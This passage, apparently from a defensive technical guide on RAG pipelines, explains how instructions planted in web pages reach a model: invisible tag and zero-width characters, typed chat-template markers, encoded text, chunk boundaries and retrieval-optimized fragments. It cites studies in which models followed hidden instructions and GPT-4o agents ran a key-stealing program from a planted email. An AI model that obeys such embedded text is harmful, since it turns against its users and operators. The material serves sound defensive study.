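The exception is a detector that looks for the unusual characters themselves, because cleaning removes them. Barach's program also scans the text before cleaning and reports invisible characters and words that mix alphabets, so that a person can review the CV. A RAG pipeline could similarly count the characters it deletes. One zero-width character in an English word may be left over from copying and pasting, but a hundred in a row are unlikely to be accidental.

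### Do models read invisible text?

How much D matters depends on whether a model can read it. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, asked five models trivia questions that contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer. He encoded the instruction either in tag characters, using one per letter, or in two zero-width characters that stood for 0 and 1, using eight per letter. He also varied whether the system prompt mentioned the hidden text and whether the model could run Python code.

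With no hint and no code tool, no model followed the instruction in more than 1.1% of runs, which is about one run in the 90 that most conditions had. With the tool alone, the rates were between 0% and 11%. They rose sharply with both the tool and a hint, because the models could then write a short program to decode the characters. Claude Opus 4 followed the instruction in every run with tag characters, while GPT-5.2 followed it in about 70% of runs with zero-width characters and almost never with tag characters. A cleaner therefore has to handle both kinds of character.

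An attacker who controls only a web page can't edit the system prompt, so the runs without hints are closer to a RAG system. On those figures, D is a small risk to an assistant that only answers questions and a larger one to an agent that can run code. But Graves didn't test a hint placed in the page itself, and newer models have since replaced all five. Other models have also done worse. Security researchers have reported since 2024 that several leading models follow text in tag characters, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026).

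These results make it harder to interpret Guo and Wei's finding that successful zero-width attacks fell from 23.2% to 7.8% with normalization alone. A fall would be expected if the instructions were like D, since cleaning E would only have made it clearer. But then the benchmark's mostly small models would have had to read invisible text far better than GPT-5.2 did without help. Guo and Wei don't explain how they wrote the instructions, so their figures can't be used to determine how well cleaning works against D or E separately.

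### Text that needs these characters

NFKC can change the meaning of text, and the Unicode Consortium warns that it "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". For example, it turns an area of 300 m² into "300 m2". It also turns 2¼ hours into "21/4 hours", because it replaces the fraction with separate digits and adds no space. NFKC also merges bold and plain letters, which can stand for different things in mathematics.

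Deleting every zero-width character damages text in several languages. The Unicode Consortium cites a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is also wrong without the non-joiner, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs a zero-width joiner to look right. In Thai and Khmer, which don't put spaces between words, a zero-width space can mark where a word ends.

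Emoji also rely on some of these characters. A family emoji can consist of several people linked by joiners, and the flags of Scotland and Wales use tag characters. Some research papers on tag characters call the whole block deprecated, but the Unicode Consortium has restored 96 of its 97 characters for use in emoji. Replacing one character in a code example can also stop the code from working.

Some deletions are harmless. A soft hyphen, for instance, invisibly marks where a word may break at the end of a line, and removing it helps a keyword search find the word.

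A pipeline can avoid much of the damage by keeping joiners only where they visibly change the text. The Unicode Consortium has rules for this in identifiers such as domain names. They allow a non-joiner between two Persian letters that would otherwise connect, but not in the middle of an English word. Applying the rules takes little computing time because joiners are rare. The pipeline can similarly keep tag characters in valid flag emoji and delete the rest.

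The pipeline can then keep two copies of each passage. The model gets a lightly cleaned copy, which is normalized with NFC and keeps the joiners that the passage's language needs. The detector gets a copy normalized with NFKC, with every invisible character deleted and look-alikes replaced. But if D is deleted only from the detector's copy, the detector finds nothing wrong and the model still receives the instruction. The light cleaning must therefore also delete any run of invisible characters long enough to carry a message.

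### Removing a model's reserved markers

Some visible strings also need cleaning because they have a special meaning in a particular model's prompts. Chat model prompts use reserved tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and the arrangement of these tokens is called a chat template.

Each reserved token also has a written form, which anybody can type into a web page. If the pipeline joins everything into one string before the tokenizer converts it to tokens, the tokenizer may turn the typed copy into the real reserved token. The retrieved passage then appears to end early, and the text after the reserved token appears to come from the user or the operator.

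The cleanest solution is to tokenize retrieved text separately, without recognizing reserved tokens, so that any reserved token typed into a page becomes ordinary word fragments. Pages that explain chat templates then stay readable. Operators who can't control the tokenizer can instead delete the strings, using a list that matches the model and is updated when the model changes. Operators using a hosted model usually have to rely on the provider for this.

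Markers should be deleted after character cleaning, because NFKC can turn a full-width imitation of a marker into the real string. The deletion needs to be repeated until the text stops changing, since removing one marker can join the text on either side into another. Barach's program also deletes any copies of its own delimiters from the CV before placing the real ones around it, so that the applicant can't close the block early. Barach tested this only on a simulated model programmed to obey instructions outside the block, so the results don't show how a real model would respond.

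A cleaner can remove the markers, but it can't stop a passage from sounding like the user. Ye and colleagues found that this resemblance can also mislead a model.

### Decoding entities and encoded strings

A web page can also encode a character as an entity, a short code that begins with an ampersand and ends with a semicolon. An attacker can encode every letter of an instruction this way, as well as zero-width characters. A filter that searches the raw HTML will miss both. An HTML parser such as Beautiful Soup decodes entities as it reads the page, so character cleaning belongs after parsing.

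The pipeline should decode entities only once, as a browser does. A programming tutorial may use entities to display a tag as text. If the pipeline decoded that text a second time and parsed the result, the tag would become real markup, and a later step might delete it.

Base64 represents data as a string of ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. A browser doesn't decode Base64 in the text of an article, so the pipeline has no reason to put the decoded version in the prompt. That could give the model a readable instruction that it might otherwise have ignored. It is safer to decode such strings only in the detector's copy. If the result reads like an instruction, the pipeline can drop the string from the passage, though this may occasionally remove a legitimate example from a page about encoding.

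## Splitting pages into chunks

After conversion and cleaning, the museum's page is plain text, and F is one readable sentence among many. A splitter then cuts this text into chunks. If it cuts F in two, the parts may not work as commands, but with common settings it rarely splits an instruction as short as F.

Engineers choose the chunk size to improve answers. *Development of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Virtual Assistant for Enhanced Information Discovery* (2026), which describes an assistant for an astronomical observatory, explains that if a chunk is too large, its embedding can be far from the embedding of a question about one part of it. Very small chunks match questions more precisely but may lack the context needed for an answer.

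### Where splitters cut

A fixed-size splitter counts tokens or characters and cuts when it reaches the limit, even in the middle of a sentence. To limit the damage, most systems repeat the end of each chunk at the start of the next. The system in *DCD* (2026) repeats 5% of the chunk size, or 10% for documents with many similar sections.

A sentence splitter fills each chunk with whole sentences until the next one would not fit. This keeps F in one piece, though it can still put the sentences of a longer instruction in different chunks.

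Many splitters combine several rules. *Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) describes the one in LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models. It cuts at line breaks first. If a piece is still too long, it cuts at spaces, and if that fails, it cuts at the character limit. Its output therefore depends on which line breaks the HTML converter leaves in the text. Beautiful Soup, for example, keeps line breaks from the HTML source that a browser would show as spaces, so a sentence that looks continuous on the page may contain several possible cutting points.

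Heading-based splitting starts a new chunk at each section heading. It works only if the converter kept the headings, as Markdown converters do. Similar methods split program documentation at function definitions. On the museum's page, F would stay in the same chunk as the rest of its section, so a question about that section would probably retrieve F too.

Semantic chunking compares the embeddings of neighbouring sentences and cuts where the similarity drops. *Breaking It Down* (2025) argues that fixed-size rules often miss such changes of subject. Semantic chunking could isolate an instruction unrelated to the page, such as a request for passwords in a paragraph on medieval pottery. Few questions about the museum would then retrieve it. But F is about admission, so it would probably stay in the same chunk as the ticket price.

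A language model can also choose where to split a page. In *Adaptive Chunking* (2026), a model reads the document and writes a search pattern for the splitter. It is told to keep paragraphs and tables whole and to keep titles with the text below them. These rules help keep an instruction in one piece, but the method also has a model read the untrusted page earlier in the pipeline, where an embedded instruction might influence it. A program should at least check that the model returned only a valid pattern.

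### When an instruction stays whole

For fixed-size splitting, the chance that an instruction stays in one piece can be calculated from the chunk length C, the overlap O and the instruction length L, all in tokens, with L no greater than C. A new chunk starts every S = C − O tokens, where S is called the stride.

A chunk contains the whole instruction if the instruction starts at one of the chunk's first C − L + 1 positions. If it starts any later, its end runs past the end of the chunk. Since a new chunk begins every S tokens, an instruction at a random position appears whole in (C − L + 1)/S chunks on average. When this number is below 1, it is also the probability that some chunk contains the whole instruction. When it is 1 or more, at least one chunk always does. So:

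chance of staying whole = min(1, (C − L + 1)/S)

When the average is between 1 and 2, the amount above 1 is the chance that the instruction appears whole in two chunks.

| Chunk length | Overlap | Instruction length | (C − L + 1)/S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 128 | 40 | 473/384 = 1.23 | Always whole, and in two chunks 23% of the time |
| 512 | 128 | 200 | 313/384 = 0.82 | Whole 82% of the time |
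| 128 | 0 | 40 | 89/128 = 0.70 | Whole 70% of the time |

The formula also implies that an instruction always stays whole if it is at most one token longer than the overlap. Engineers added overlap to avoid splitting the sentences that answer questions, and it keeps embedded instructions whole equally well.

The next table applies the formula to the settings of some common products. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists the first three from the vendors' documentation. The LangChain settings are the defaults that De Stefano and colleagues used in 2024. LangChain counts characters, so the table converts its settings to tokens at roughly four characters per token of English.

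| Product | Chunk size | Overlap | Longest instruction that always stays whole | Chance for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Search (recommended) | 512 tokens | 128 tokens | 129 tokens | 82% |
| Google RAG Engine | 1,024 tokens | 256 tokens | 257 tokens | 100% |
| LlamaIndex SentenceSplitter | 1,024 tokens | 200 tokens | 201 tokens | 100% |
| LangChain | 1,000 characters | 200 characters | about 50 tokens | about 25% |

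Chen and colleagues also list Google Agent Search, which limits chunks to 500 tokens by default, but give no overlap for it. F is 40 tokens long, so it would stay whole under all four settings in the table. Even with the 5% overlap in *DCD*, a 512-token splitter would keep F whole about 97% of the time.

Splitters depart from the formula when they move a cut to the nearest sentence or line break. A page shorter than one chunk, as the museum's may well be, isn't cut at all. The formula also assumes that the instruction's position is random, but an attacker chooses its position and length. It therefore estimates how often an instruction is cut by accident, and the operator can't rely on such cuts for protection.

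### Why a cut instruction can still work

Suppose a cut does divide F, leaving the part addressed to AI systems in one chunk and the words about free entry in the next. The second chunk then contains a false statement about the price. A model that would never obey F might still repeat that statement to a visitor as fact.

When a long instruction is split between two chunks, the overlap can leave much of it in each. With 512-token chunks and a 128-token overlap, a 200-token instruction is split 18% of the time. One chunk then contains at least its first 129 tokens and the next contains at least its last 129. Either part may be enough for the model to act on.

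The search may also retrieve both chunks. They come from the same part of the page, so a question that matches one may well match the other. The prompt then contains the whole instruction again, possibly with another passage between the two chunks.

In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested instructions deliberately split into parts. Agents acted on them in 61.4% of trials on average across seven models. The researchers had written and repeatedly adjusted the parts so that an agent would combine them, so an instruction that a splitter cuts by accident should work less often. Still, the result shows that splitting an instruction does not reliably disable it.

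Some systems use neighbour retrieval, which fetches the best-matching chunk and the chunks immediately before and after it. If a cut divides F between two neighbouring chunks and either one is the best match, the system retrieves both.

In parent retrieval, the system searches small "child" chunks but gives the model the larger "parent" chunk or page that contains the match. The observatory's assistant uses this method to combine precise matching with fuller context. If a visitor asks about tickets, the child chunk with the price matches, and its parent may include F, even if F was split across child chunks or doesn't resemble the question.

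With parent retrieval, the formula should use the length and overlap of the parent chunks. Reducing the child chunks to 128 tokens gives no protection if the model receives the whole page.

### What a detector sees in one chunk

Splitting can also hide an instruction from a detector. If F is split across two chunks, a detector that checks one chunk at a time receives an unfinished request in the first and a claim about admission in the second. It may pass both, and neighbour or parent retrieval may then rejoin them in the prompt.

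Scanning the page before splitting it avoids this problem, and for pages indexed in advance it adds no delay for the user. Some detectors can't read a whole page at once, so the operator has to divide the text into windows for them too. By the same formula, the windows must overlap by at least 199 tokens to ensure that every instruction of up to 200 tokens fits entirely within one of them. These windows don't have to match the chunks that the system stores.

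Once the detector finds an instruction, the system has to remove it from every chunk that contains any of it. With 512-token chunks and a 128-token overlap, 23% of 40-token instructions appear whole in two chunks, and others appear whole in one and partly in another. Dropping only the first chunk that triggers the detector could leave a complete copy in the index.

If the system later joins chunks or fetches parents, a second scan of the assembled text can catch instructions that were incomplete in the stored chunks. This scan has to run while the user waits, but a system that always passes on whole parent pages can mostly avoid the delay by scanning them in advance.

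### Tests with embedded instructions

Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) ran the most direct test of chunking in *Neural Exec*. They used an automated search to create strings that make a model more likely to obey the instruction next to them, then tested how often the instruction and its string appeared together in the retrieved passages.

For each trial, they took a question and inserted the instruction at a random point in the encyclopedia paragraph that answered it. They mixed this paragraph with unrelated ones, split the text with LangChain's recursive splitter and searched the chunks with the question. They ran 500 trials for each string and setting. A trial counted as a success only if a retrieved chunk contained the complete instruction and string.

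With chunks of 500 characters, the new strings and their instructions survived about 80% of the time on average. Smaller chunks lowered this rate because they split more instructions and left less of the surrounding paragraph to match the question. Handwritten attack strings from earlier work survived less often. Many ran over several lines, and newlines were the main cause of breakage because the splitter cuts there first.

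The 80% figure covers splitting and retrieval together, so the splitter alone must have left at least that share of the instructions whole. No language model answered the questions in this test, so the figure is not an attack success rate. Pasquini and colleagues also counted every cut instruction as a failure, although a model might have followed one of the pieces or received both.

More recent evidence suggests that chunk size matters little in the usual range. When Guo and Wei increased it from 256 to 512 and 768, the attack success rate changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. They kept the overlap at 128, so short instructions stay whole at all three sizes and, according to the formula, their success rate should change little.

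### Tests with false content

Most other studies of chunking concern corpus poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents containing false information in a collection so that the system retrieves them and gives a wrong answer. The documents don't have to contain instructions. In these studies, the attack success rate is the share of questions that receive the attacker's answer.

The results apply only partly to embedded instructions. False claims and instructions both have to be retrieved before they can affect the answer, so chunking can weaken both by making the planted passage a poorer match for the question. But an instruction may need a whole sentence to work, while a false price can change the answer in three words.

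De Stefano and colleagues planted false answers to 119 questions in a collection with about 3,000 unrelated documents. They varied ten settings of a LangChain system, including chunk sizes from 400 to 1,800 characters and overlaps from 0 to 800. Overall, the settings had limited effect on the attacks, and the combination that best resisted them also severely damaged the system's normal function.

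One of their experiments does show the effect of splitting. They added text to the planted documents to make them rank higher in the search. When this text was at the start of a document, the splitter could separate it from the false answer. The system then gave the false answer to 18.3% of questions, no better for the attacker than the 19.3% without added text. When the added text was next to the false answer, the rate rose to 27.4%. Splitting therefore weakened the attack only when the two parts were far apart in the document.

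In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this weakness in more detail. They compared three published poisoning methods (PoisonedRAG, The RAG Paradox and Joint-GCG) with a new method that writes each passage to make sense on its own and match the question wherever the text is split. They tested all four on three question-answering datasets with six language models, including LLaMA-2-7B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

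Nie and colleagues measured the effect of chunking by dividing the similarity between the question and the best-matching chunk by the similarity between the question and the whole document. They call this ratio the signal retention rate. A rate of 1 means the best chunk matches the question as well as the whole document does. They found that rerankers reliably selected chunks with a rate of 0.70 or more.

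In a sample of 100 documents split into 128-character chunks, the three earlier methods had median rates between 0.30 and 0.34, and every document was below 0.70. The new method had a median of 0.81, with 7% of documents below 0.70. With 512-character chunks, its median rose to 0.95, and the earlier methods reached about 0.7.

These chunks are much smaller than those in the product settings above. A 128-character chunk holds only about 30 tokens, so F would always be cut. Even a 512-character chunk holds only about 130 tokens.

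Nie and colleagues then compared a simple system, which retrieved whole documents, with one that used chunking and a reranker. The ranges below cover all datasets and models.

| Poisoning method | Whole documents, no reranker | Chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| The RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| New method | 90–96% | 89–96% |

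The drop is large for the earlier methods, and the system recovered most of its accuracy. On one dataset, GPT-4o answered 45% of questions correctly without an attack, 40% with PoisonedRAG's documents in the collection, and 14% with the new method's documents.

But this comparison added both chunking and reranking, so the whole drop can't be attributed to chunking. The new method's success rates in the table are closer to its results with 512-character chunks than to those with smaller chunks, which suggests that the comparison used that size. If so, the earlier methods were close to the 0.70 threshold after splitting, and the reranker may have caused much of the drop.

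Nie and colleagues also tested the new method with different chunk sizes and two ways of making embeddings, early and late chunking. Early chunking embeds each chunk separately. Late chunking runs the whole document through the embedding model first, so each chunk's embedding also reflects the text around it.

| Chunk size in characters | Success with early chunking | Success with late chunking |
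|---|---|---|
| 128 | about 80–86% | about 70–77% |
| 256 | about 80–89% | about 80–86% |
| 512 | about 88–94% | about 87–94% |

Very small chunks and late chunking together reduced the new method's success rate by up to about 20 percentage points, but it still succeeded at least 70% of the time. Chunks of one short sentence would also be impractical for many systems unless those systems fetched the surrounding text too.

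The paper is less clear about how much of the new method's success comes from preparing for different ways of splitting the page. In the results table, removing this preparation lowers the success rate with GPT-4o from 92% to 61%, but the discussion gives the drop as 11 points instead of 31. The table and the discussion also differ on which part of the method matters most. These inconsistencies don't affect the main comparison, but they make the explanation for it less certain.

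Chen and colleagues tested chunking at a more typical size, using planted documents that promoted a product or practice through a false claim. They split a Wikipedia collection of up to two million documents into 512-token chunks with a 128-token overlap, then repeated their attack. Chunking gave no protection, and the attack's success rate rose slightly in all six comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.36 percentage points. With 40 planted documents among two million, for example, it rose from 29.49% to 29.74%.

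The planted documents were about 430 to 650 tokens long. Most were slightly too long for one chunk and needed very few cuts. The test is therefore weak evidence about attacks spread over a long page, but a fair guide to short planted pages and posts.

An operator can measure the effect on a particular system by moving the cuts. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) describes testing RAG systems for faults at chunk boundaries by merging or dividing chunks, or by splitting the documents again from a different starting point, such as half a chunk further on. The operator could put a harmless test instruction on a sample page, split the page from several starting points and record how often the whole instruction reaches the prompt. The count should use the final prompt, after the system has added any neighbouring or parent chunks. Checking only the stored chunks could overstate how effective the cuts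 are.

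## Choosing passages: embedding, retrieval, reranking and source rules

The museum's page is now a set of cleaned chunks, and the system turns each one into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. This step doesn't disarm an embedded instruction, because the index stores the chunk's text alongside its embedding. When an embedding matches a question, the system puts the stored text in the prompt, so F reaches the model word for word. The embedding affects only which chunks enter the prompt.

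### How the system ranks chunks

Most systems compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them. For a question q and a chunk c:

sim(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

The top part, the dot product, multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom part multiplies the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is between −1 and 1, and a higher score means a closer match. With top-k retrieval, a chunk enters the prompt if fewer than k other chunks score higher.

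Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a question about the ticket price has the embedding (3, 4) and the system retrieves two chunks.

| Chunk | Embedding | Similarity to the question | Retrieved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket prices | (4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 | Yes |
| Group bookings | (12, 5) | 56/65 = 0.86 | Yes |
| Opening hours | (1, 0) | 3/5 = 0.60 | No |
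| An instruction unrelated to the museum | (4, −3) | 0/25 = 0.00 | No |

The system doesn't retrieve the instruction because it has nothing to do with the question. Now suppose somebody puts the same instruction inside the paragraph on ticket prices. The paragraph's embedding moves towards the instruction's, say to (24, 7), and its similarity to the question falls from 0.96 to 0.80. That is still the second-highest score, so the system retrieves the paragraph, including the instruction.

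Keyword search compares words instead, so it misses paraphrases. BM25, a widely used formula, gives a chunk points for each word it shares with the question. Rare words earn more points than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a long chunk scores lower than a short one with the same matches. Hybrid search combines the keyword and embedding rankings. None of these methods checks whether a passage is true, or whether its author meant it for a human visitor or a model.

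Top-k retrieval always returns k chunks if the index has that many, even when none of them is relevant. An operator can also set a similarity threshold, so that the system drops any chunk that scores below it. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would keep out the unrelated instruction even if the index held only one other chunk. The operator must set the threshold separately for each embedding model, because models give different scores to equally relevant text.

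A reranker scores the best candidates again. It processes the question and the chunk together, so it can relate each word of one to each word of the other, which an embedding model can't do. Nie and colleagues note that rerankers give higher scores to coherent passages that answer the question directly, which helps explain why earlier poisoning methods often failed in their test with chunking and reranking. But the museum's ticket paragraph does answer the question directly, so a reranker would probably move it up, along with F.

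Some rerankers check passages for signs of manipulation as well as for relevance. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) makes small random changes to the scoring and takes into account how unstable each passage's result is when reordering the list. The idea is that text tuned to match one question should give less stable results than text that is really about the subject. An ordinary page with one added sentence, like the museum's, may not show this instability.

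A small reranking model that only outputs a score can misjudge a passage, but it can't do anything else. A general language model used as a reranker may also follow an instruction in the untrusted text about how to rank the passages.

### How hard it is to get planted text retrieved

Many tests of indirect prompt injection start with the malicious text already in the prompt, so they can't show how often retrieval would have kept it out. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), a USENIX Security paper, tested retrieval on 11 standard collections from the BEIR benchmark, which cover subjects from medicine to finance and contain between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents each. For each of 100 questions per collection, the researchers planted one malicious document and recorded whether it was among the five documents retrieved.

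When the planted document contained only an instruction, the system never retrieved it in any collection. After the researchers added a fragment of 5 to 10 tokens optimized for the question, the document reached the top five results almost every time in seven of the collections. In MS MARCO (web passages) and ArguAna (arguments), the rate typically passed 80% only with fragments of about 15 tokens. The best earlier method in their comparison reached only about 20% on ArguAna.

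The attacker has to target a particular question, but preparing the text for one question cost only about $0.21 with OpenAI's embedding model.

Chang and colleagues also tested eight embedding models, from an older open one with 110 million parameters to commercial services. The planted text reached the top five for 90% of questions with OpenAI's model and for every question with the other seven. The test used only FiQA, a collection of financial questions, so the results may not hold for other subjects.

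Attackers do worse if they don't know which embedding model the system uses. Text optimized for any of the other seven models reached the top five results from OpenAI's model for 0% to 30% of questions. But text optimized for OpenAI's model reached the top five for an average of 74% of questions across all eight models, so keeping the model secret only partly protects the system. All 64 published results in this comparison are multiples of 10%, which suggests that it used about ten questions, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

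To explain why some questions resisted the attack, Chang and colleagues measured "corpus competition", the similarity between the question and the fifth-best clean document, which is the score planted text must exceed. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, it averaged about 0.64 and the attack always succeeded. On MS MARCO, it averaged about 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. The number of documents made no visible difference, since FEVER, with 5.4 million, was as vulnerable as NFCorpus, with 36,000.

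A question that many good pages answer is therefore harder to attack than an obscure one. Several travel sites may list the museum's ticket price, but perhaps no page explains whether visitors may bring a cello, so a planted page about that would have little competition. Raising k also helps the attacker, because the tenth-best clean document scores no higher than the fifth-best. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) treats a collection's subject area as a separate security variable, so an operator should be cautious about applying results from a public benchmark to a specialist collection.

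The researchers tested three defences:

- Rewording the user's question before the search reduced retrieval of the planted text by less than 10% on most collections. The reduction disappeared once the attacker prepared for several wordings.
- Masking random tokens in the documents had a negligible effect.
- A perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model finds improbable, worked at first but failed against an adaptive attack.

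They didn't test hybrid search or rerankers. Either might lower the retrieval rate, at least until attackers write for those steps too.

Retrieving a malicious instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will obey it. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues planted a malicious email in an archive of real company email and had AI agents answer ten routine questions from it. The agents often reworded the questions, but the search still returned the optimized email in at least 98% of cases. A single GPT-4o agent then ran a program that stole login keys in only 2% to 4% of runs. When several GPT-4o agents shared the work, the rate was 72% to 80%. The researchers suggest that the agent running the code never read the email and trusted the code because it came from another agent.

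The optimized emails' average similarity to the agents' searches ranged from 0.77 to 0.89. If these scores are comparable with those in the 11 collections, a threshold high enough to exclude the emails would also exclude many relevant documents. A threshold can exclude unrelated text, but text optimized to look relevant will usually pass.

### Instructions inside relevant pages

This study's finding that a plain instruction is never retrieved applies to an instruction stored as a separate document. F is in a chunk about tickets, and a question about tickets retrieves that chunk because it contains the price, so F needs no optimization. Pasquini and colleagues tested instructions placed inside the paragraph that answered the question, and about 80% of them reached the retrieved passages.

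Many attackers are in this position, because anyone who runs a site can add a sentence to a page that people already ask about. The census found that site operators had supplied most of the instructions. A relevance test gives little protection against these attackers because their pages are relevant.

A system that opens whole pages from search results does not check the relevance of individual passages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which a search engine finds web pages and a language model reads them to write a short answer. The search engine ranks each page as a whole, so once the system opens the museum's page, the model receives every sentence that survives conversion, including any unrelated to the question.

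An operator can restore part of the barrier by splitting the opened page into chunks and passing on only those that match the question. If a visitor asks about tickets, a demand for passwords in the museum's section on pottery would probably stay out, though F would still get in. This doesn't work when the user asks for a summary, because every part of the page is relevant.

### Rules about sources

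Source rules filter pages by where they come from rather than what they contain. The strictest is an allowlist, which accepts pages only from listed sites. It doesn't depend on judging whether a sentence is malicious, so an attacker can't get past it by rewording the instruction. An allowlist suits an assistant that answers from a company's manuals or a few dozen official sites. For a general search assistant, it would exclude most of the web, including many small sites that are the best source on their own subject.

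An allowlist fails if the malicious text is on an accepted site. A list for tourists would naturally include the museum's own site, which somebody has tampered with. Comments, forum posts and freely editable wiki pages also share a domain with text that the operator trusts. The rule therefore needs to cover sections of a site as well as whole domains, so that a system can accept a news site but exclude its comments. The system should also check the final address after any redirects, since a link on an accepted site can lead elsewhere.

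A system can also score each source by domain reputation and prefer the higher-scoring ones without banning the rest. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) suggest basing this score on a page's position in the search results, or on a measure such as PageRank, which scores a page by the links that point to it. They argue that an attacker will find it harder to place a page first than tenth, because search companies have spent more than two decades making their rankings harder to manipulate.

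Xiang and colleagues are more sceptical and do not treat ranking or timestamps as reliable, because attackers can manipulate both. The two views fit different systems. A web search engine uses links and a site's history as well as its text, and links and history are hard to fake. An index that ranks chunks only by embedding similarity has no such evidence, so a high rank shows only that a passage matches the question. Chang and colleagues got a passage into the top five results of such an index for about 20 cents.

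Reputation is also a poor guide to whether a new or compromised page is safe. A respected site keeps its links and history right after an attacker breaks into it. An operator that indexes pages in advance could hold back large changes to a page until they pass a check, but the assistant would then sometimes give outdated information, such as last month's ticket price.

Duplicate removal stops one text from filling several of the k places, which leaves room for other sources. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the embeddings of the retrieved documents, treats two as near-duplicates if their cosine similarity is at least 0.98, and keeps only the higher-ranked one. This also prevents five copies of a false page from looking like five independent reports.

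Deduplication does not remove an instruction that appears only once, because it always keeps one copy of a passage. If somebody republishes a museum's page with one sentence added, the two versions may have almost identical embeddings, and the system will discard the original if the altered copy ranks higher. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the copy from the more trusted site.

### Answering from each passage separately

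Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG to limit how much any one passage can affect the answer. In an ordinary system, the model reads all the passages in one prompt, so an instruction in one of them can affect how it uses the rest. RobustRAG separates them. The keyword version works as follows:

1. The model answers the question from each passage on its own, and replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
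2. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer.
3. The program keeps the keywords that appear in at least min(0.2n, 3) answers, where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know".
4. The model answers the question again from those keywords alone, without the passages.

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages about the museum's ticket price and F is one of them. If F works, one answer is "free" and the other nine are "12 euros". With n = 10 the threshold is 2, so the system discards "free", which appears only once, and the final answer is correct.

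If only four of the ten passages mention the price, the threshold falls to 0.8 and the filter no longer removes "free", which appears in just one passage's answer. At these settings, which Xiang and colleagues used for short answers, the filter removes a false keyword found in a single answer only if at least six passages produce an answer. If the museum's page is the only source for the price, there are no other answers to outweigh it.

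For their main tests, Xiang and colleagues used 100 questions from each question-answering dataset and 50 requests for short biographies. They retrieved ten passages for each with Google Search and made one malicious. On two short-answer datasets, with Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, embedded instructions succeeded in 66–97% of trials without a defence and in 10–15% with RobustRAG. Accuracy under attack rose from 1–8% to 55–72%. A second version of RobustRAG combines the model's probabilities for each next word instead of counting keywords. It cut attack success to 5–7%, but it needs access to those probabilities.

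For some questions, RobustRAG also guarantees a correct answer whatever a malicious passage contains. Suppose an attacker controls one of ten passages in a multiple-choice test. If the leading answer from the other nine is ahead by at least two votes, the attacker's one vote can't change the winner. This check certified a correct answer for 69% to 71% of the multiple-choice questions. A more complicated check on keywords certified 26% to 38% of the short-answer questions. The guarantee weakens as the attacker controls more passages, and it disappears when half of them are malicious.

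In tests by Xiang and colleagues, responses took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as usual with this method. Short answers stayed about as accurate as before in most cases, but keywords are a poor basis for longer text. On the biographies, Mistral's quality score without an attack fell from 78 to 65 out of 100. The method also works poorly on questions whose answer combines facts from several passages.

The operator of an agent should also give the model no tools until the final answer, because the model still reads the malicious passage in full in step 1. If it can send email or run code at that point, an instruction in the passage may take effect before any counting begins.

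### Looking for groups of similar passages

RobustRAG treats agreement between passages as a sign of truth, which an attacker can exploit by planting several false pages that agree. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead treats close similarity between passages as a warning sign. Attackers often generate many versions of one false claim, so the planted texts tend to resemble each other more closely than legitimate pages do.

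The first stage of TrustRAG uses k-means clustering to split the embeddings of the retrieved passages into two groups and looks for a suspiciously dense group. It also measures how much wording the passages share. If a group contains one malicious passage and one benign one, they will share few phrases, so the system keeps both to avoid discarding the benign one.

In the second stage, the model generates information about the question from its training. It then compares this with the remaining passages, groups the consistent information and discards what seems irrelevant or malicious. Finally, it assesses whether the generated or the retrieved information gives the more reliable answer.

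The table below gives attack success rates for planted false claims that contain no instructions. The questions come from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and the model is Llama 3.1 8B.

| False passages among five | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, first stage only | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
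| 4 | 98% | 75% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

RobustRAG gets steadily worse as the number of false passages grows. TrustRAG's clustering works better with more of them, because a single false passage forms no cluster to detect. RobustRAG may also be at a disadvantage in this comparison, because with five passages and the default settings, its threshold never rises above one answer, so it would keep every keyword.

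Zhou and colleagues found much the same with a single embedded instruction. Across three models and three datasets, the instruction succeeded in 28% to 98% of trials without a defence, 35% to 67% with clustering alone and 1% to 9% with both stages. So against one instruction among k passages, nearly all the protection comes from the second stage, in which a language model judges the suspicious text.

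The second stage has a weakness that doesn't show up in these datasets. When all five passages were false, TrustRAG still answered 83% of the questions correctly, so it must have relied mainly on what the model already knew. That works for well-known facts, but people use RAG largely to look up obscure or changing ones. A model is unlikely to know a small museum's ticket price, and if it remembers an old price, it may reject the correct new one as a conflict.

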